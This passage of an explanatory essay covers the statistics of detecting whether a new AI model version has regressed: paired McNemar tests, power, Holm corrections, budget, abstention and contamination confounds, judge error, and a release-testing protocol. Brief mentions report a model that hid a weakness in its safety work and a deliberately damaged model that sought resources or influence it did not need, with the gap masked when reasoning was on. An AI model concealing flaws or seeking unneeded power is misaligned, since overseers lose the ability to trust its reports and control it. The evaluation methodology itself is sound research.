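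When both versions answer the same questions, there is a better method, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends: compare them question by question. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. Suppose that on GPQA Diamond the new version gets 14 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 6 right that the old one got wrong. That is again a 4-point drop. If the versions were equally good, each of these 20 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

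p = 2 × [C(20, 14) + C(20, 15) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ = about 0.12

Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test and by convention call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The same 4-point drop would be stronger evidence if it came from nine newly wrong answers and one newly right (p = 0.02), and weaker if it came from 30 newly wrong and 22 newly right (p = 0.33). A one-sided test for drops only would halve these values, but the researcher has to choose it before seeing the results.

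*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used this test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model make it less accurate. Two runs of the same Llama model with random sampling turned off still differed on 1.3% of scores, because tiny rounding errors can change a model's output. Changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%. None of these runs showed a significant drop. A version that stored part of its working data at lower precision flipped 9.0% of scores and scored 0.79 points lower over about 25,000 questions, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Another compressed version flipped 8.7%, but its gains and losses cancelled out. Flips therefore indicate a drop only when significantly more answers go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

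A test that finds no significant drop may just be too small. Its power is the chance that it detects a real drop of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With separate samples of questions, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the value for 80% power at the 5% level. Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 questions per model. If the models answer the same questions, the share of flips replaces the expression in square brackets. About 1,200 questions are enough if 6% of the answers flip, and about 2,000 if 10% do.

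Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For two unpaired scores near 90% on GPQA Diamond, that is more than 8 points, so a finding of "no significant drop" doesn't rule out quite a large one.

All of these formulas assume independent questions, but paraphrases of one question are not independent, and neither are repeated attempts at it. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free software library for comparing test results, notes that standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones when they account for such groups. Kaplan's tests of two kinds of conduct have 180 prompts each, but these are six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, so the calculations treat them as 30 units. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026)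 has a similar problem because it uses five pairs of runs for each task, so it also reports how many whole tasks each model gained or lost.

Running the old version twice is a simple way to check how much scores vary by chance. In Kaplan's study, two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points on one set of 180 prompts. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, which matches the expected error rate of 5%. Similar totals can also hide changes on individual items. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a retest, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18.

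BridgeMind's two runs had six tasks in common. Okoth quotes the computer scientist Paul Calcraft, who says Opus 4.6's score on those tasks fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one fabrication. (The 87.6% doesn't match the 83.3% in the original post, so the two figures probably use different scoring.) With six tasks and no repeated runs, a 2.2-point difference is no evidence of a change.

### Many tests

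A new model often comes with dozens of benchmark scores, and someone looking for a drop will usually find one. With the usual two-sided threshold, an unchanged property has a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" drop. For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = about 0.40

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value has to reach 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real drops. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19, then 0.05 / 18, and stops at the first that fails. If the three smallest are 0.0010, 0.0026 and 0.0200, the first two pass under Holm's method, but only the first passes under Bonferroni's. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* uses Holm's method for its 18 tests.

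Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the significance threshold stricter, so each test needs more questions. Keeping 80% power at a threshold of 0.0025 takes almost twice as many questions as at 0.05. A researcher can avoid much of this increase by naming a few hypotheses before running anything, in a dated document filed somewhere that states which property might have dropped, which test will measure it and under what settings. The correction then has to cover only the named tests, and any other finding is a lead for the next study. *Calculation and rejection diverge* labels which of its comparisons were planned in this way. The researchers fixed 28 of the 40 in writing before the main runs, and they applied Holm's method both to those 28 and to all 40.

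Choosing the largest of several drops also exaggerates its size, because luck probably made it larger. Kaplan first looked at seven kinds of conduct in a deliberately damaged model and found a drop of about 18 points in one of them. With newly written questions, the drop was still clearly real but only 12 points.

Nobody can calculate a correction for drops that circulate online, because nobody knows how many people ran a test, found no drop and posted nothing. Frequent alerts have the same weakness, and chance alone would trigger Amin's excursion alert for about a fifth of all models. The best remedy is to test again with new questions. A drop that was only luck has a 2.5% chance of reappearing, while a real one will usually reappear if the new test is large enough.

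### Unequal conditions

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that the model is the cause. When Kübler and colleagues tested one compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. They ran the same version in other software, found a much smaller drop, and concluded that the first program had a bug.

Most mismatches are less obvious. The withdrawn claim that reasoning made models less tactful came from comparing older reasoning models with newer chat models. BridgeMind compared scores from different sets of tasks. If its scores and Calcraft's are on roughly the same scale, Opus 4.6 averaged about 64% on the 24 added tasks, so harder tasks can explain nearly the whole drop.

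Some users of Claude had better grounds for complaint. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its programming tool to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
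- On 16 April, it told the model to keep most final replies under 100 words. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The product really did get worse for these users, although the model was the same. None of the three changes was in effect on 12 April, so they don't support BridgeMind's claim.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many reported gains from RLVR combine real improvement with the effects of a larger budget for the trained model, fewer abstentions, and test questions that were in the training data.

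The budget can greatly change a score. A model that solves each problem 20% of the time scores 20% with one try, but 67% if only one of five tries has to be correct. A study that gives the trained model five tries and the original only one could therefore report a 47-point gain even if the training had no effect.

To see how much scores depend on the set-up, Tu and colleagues reran seven trained models with the same prompts, checker and budget, averaging 32 attempts at each problem. These are some of the results, in per cent:

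| Model | Test | Reported | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |

The reported score was higher than the rerun in eight of the 14 comparisons and lower in six, with a median difference of 1.3 points. A few reported scores were badly inflated, but most were not. Part of the scatter arises because the tests are small. The AIME, for example, has only 30 problems a year, and Tu and colleagues find that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

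The comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so these reruns don't measure how much each *gain* shrank. Open-RS3's gain would shrink from about 22 points to 6 if its starting model scored 25% under both set-ups, but it might hardly change if the original set-up had inflated the starting model's score as well. Tu and colleagues do conclude that several well-known gains shrink or vanish once the budgets match, though they still consider RLVR effective.

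Their evidence on abstention is more direct. They counted how many factual questions each model left unanswered, and measured accuracy on the questions that the models being compared had all attempted:

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B chat model | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
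| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models answered about 2,400 more questions than the chat model but were no more accurate on the questions the chat model also answered. Any increase in their number of correct answers would therefore come from attempting more questions. DeepSeek-R1 also abstained less than its predecessor, but it was more accurate on the questions both models answered.

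The same answers can show a gain or a drop depending on how a test counts abstentions. From o1 to o3, for example, the share of PersonQA questions answered correctly rose by 12 points, but accuracy on attempted questions fell from 75% to 64%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's standing in independent tests also fell significantly when the testers counted refusals as failures.

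To test for contamination, Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the right answer on 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older test, but on none from the 2025 AIME. The AIME is much harder, so the model would probably have scored low on it anyway. But it is hard to see how it could answer so many MATH-500 problems with the last fifth missing unless it had been trained on many of them.

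McFadyen and colleagues measured how the token budget affects scores on different tests. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about the same on research-level mathematics, though on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, and on HealthBench, going beyond the usual budget added only about 0.3 points. Newer models tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a tight limit can hide their progress. The researchers recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets, across a wide range.

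They also found that scoring only a model's best submission, as they did in their main results, can hide a drop. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so scores were lower when the researchers counted only the last submission.

Each of these mismatches can work in either direction:

| Mismatch | Creates a false drop if | Hides a real drop if |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The limit cuts off a newer model that reasons for longer | The newer model gets more tries or tokens |
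| Abstention | The score covers only attempted questions, and the newer model attempts harder ones | The score counts only right answers, and lucky guesses replace lost knowledge |
| Contamination | The older model had memorized the test | The newer model had memorized it |

The setting used in a test can hide a drop. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and then tested how often the model turned down chances to gain resources or influence it didn't need. With reasoning on, which is the default, its rate differed by only 1.2 points from that of a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Someone who tested only the default setting would have missed the drop, and an operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would have been running a model that behaved differently. Kaplan deliberately damaged a small model, so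 ordinary updates may not have the same effect.

### Flaws in the test

Even a fair comparison can miss a real drop if the model scores near the top of the test, which is a common problem. Suppose a loss of skill cuts a model's odds of answering correctly by 40%. On a test where it used to score 50%, it will fall to 37.5%, but on an easy test where it scored 98%, it will fall only to 96.7%. Scores near the ceiling also vary less by chance, but not by enough to make the smaller drop as easy to detect. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had passed 80% on 27 of the 52 benchmarks those companies used. They also found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. This is reasonable for measuring progress, but it leaves no published scores in which a later drop would appear.

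AI judges often score properties such as tact or safe refusal. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used 141 replies and three judges to estimate how much each source contributed to the uncertainty in a safety score. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the score. The judges' share rose to 73% when it also included their disagreements about particular replies and their different reactions to the prompt's wording. In this analysis and another on political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

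More questions don't solve this problem. In simplified form, with N questions and M judges,

variance of the score = (question variance / N) + (judge variance / M)

Suppose results vary between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points, and judges differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 3. With 200 questions and one judge, the standard error is 4.1 points. Using 2,000 questions with one judge reduces it only to 3.1, and adding more questions can't bring it below 3. Using three judges on the original 200 questions reduces it to 3.3, nearly as low as one judge on 2,000. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion about how large such tests should be.

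This calculation is for a single score. Comparing two versions is easier, because a judge who is equally harsh to both lowers both scores, and the harshness cancels out of the difference. Kaplan relies on this to argue that an imperfect judge can still detect change. But the harshness doesn't cancel when a judge reacts differently to the two versions, as happened with GPT-5's emotional support, which one judge scored far lower than two others did. Several judges should therefore score both versions, to check whether they agree on the difference.

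AI judges should also agree with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human raters is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The best correlation between the emotional-support judge and the people in those conversations was 0.40, or 0.16 when squared. By this rule of thumb, that judge can't support claims about how people experienced the conversations.

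The effect of prompt wording is less predictable. On MMLU, an academic knowledge test, Messing found that four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Other work that Messing cites found a 76-point range from formatting alone. A prompt developed on an older model can also disadvantage a newer one, as GPT-5 Mini's relevance judgments showed. Testing both models with several wordings, including one written for the newer model, helps distinguish a lost ability from a poor match with one prompt.

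The hardest flaw to detect is a test that doesn't measure the property it is named for. Messing distinguishes reliability (a measurement repeats) from validity (it measures the right thing). Adding questions and judges improves only reliability. Deveci and Ataman raise a similar doubt about reasoning tests, because models that score very high on one benchmark often score much lower on a new one of the same type. The new benchmark may be harder, or familiarity with the old questions may have raised the earlier scores.

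Researchers have to judge a test's validity from evidence, because no formula gives it. Two differently built tests of the same property should both show the drop. If they disagree, as IFEval and MT-Bench did about s1.1-32B, they are probably measuring different things. Reading the newly wrong answers will often show whether the model failed at what the test is supposed to measure or just answered in the wrong format. Researchers can also damage a model on purpose, as Kaplan did, and check that its score falls. If it doesn't, a steady score on that test is no reassurance that other models have kept the ability.

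### Size

Statistical significance depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the drop, so it doesn't measure importance. The 0.79-point drop that Kübler and colleagues found is very unlikely to be chance, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 points. A company might accept that drop for a model that is cheaper to run. The earlier 14-to-6 split isn't significant, but its interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 8.4. If a company can tolerate a loss of 2 points, the first model passes, but the company needs more data before it can clear the second.

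What a drop costs depends on how often people use the model for that task and on what each error does:

monthly cost = size of drop × uses per month × average cost of an extra error

In one invented case, a popular assistant answers questions about medicine doses. Most of its errors are harmless, but a few do great harm. In another invented case, a small firm wants each reply to end with a fixed phrase, and a short program adds the phrase when the model leaves it out.

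| | Doses of medicine | Closing phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% → 99.8% | 95% → 75% |
| Uses per month | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Extra errors per month | 10,000 | 200 |
| Average cost of an extra error | $50 | $0.01 |
| Monthly cost | $500,000 | $2 |

The drop of a tenth of a point is by far the more serious of the two, but an ordinary benchmark would miss it. On 198 questions, the old version would make 0.2 errors on average and the new one 0.4. If each model answered a different set of questions, detecting the change would take about 23,500 questions per model. Where errors are rare but serious, developers therefore have to monitor real use as well.

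Errors also do more harm when nobody notices them. A confidently stated wrong date is harder to spot than a missing phrase, and the weakness in GPT-6 Astra's safety work was worse still because the model hid it. An upgrade that improves the average can also do harm if it breaks cases that a customer relied on.

The easier a drop is to fix, the less evidence is needed before acting on it. Anthropic had tested the length limits in its prompt for several weeks without finding a drop. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One bad result among many tests could be luck, and Anthropic published no error bars. But deleting a sentence was so easy that there was little reason to wait for stronger evidence. Retraining a model, or returning to an older and weaker one, has large enough drawbacks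 to justify a larger test first.

### A protocol for a new release

A careful user with access to both versions can apply these checks without knowing how the developer trained either one.

1. Before running anything, write down up to five properties that matter, one main test for each, and the largest drop you could accept.
2. Give both versions the same questions, prompt, tools, token limit and number of tries. Record the exact model names, the dates and the reasoning setting.
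3. Run the old version twice. If it differs from itself by as much as the drop you care about, add questions before going on. For a 2-point drop, plan on 1,200 to 2,000.
4. Count the newly wrong and newly right answers, and calculate the exact p-value and a confidence interval. Use Holm's method across the named tests. The *evalci* library and the code that Kübler and colleagues published can help with the statistics.
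5. Count right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and cut-off replies separately, and read a sample of the newly wrong ones.
6. If a drop remains, repeat the test with a larger budget, with reasoning on and off, and with a second wording. Where an AI scores the answers, add two more judges and some human ratings. Then try a one-line instruction that asks for the missing behaviour, to check for suppression.
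7. Confirm the drop on questions that neither you nor, as far as you can tell, the developer has used before.
8. Estimate the monthly cost of the extra errors, and compare it with the value of what the new version does better and with the price of the cheapest repair.
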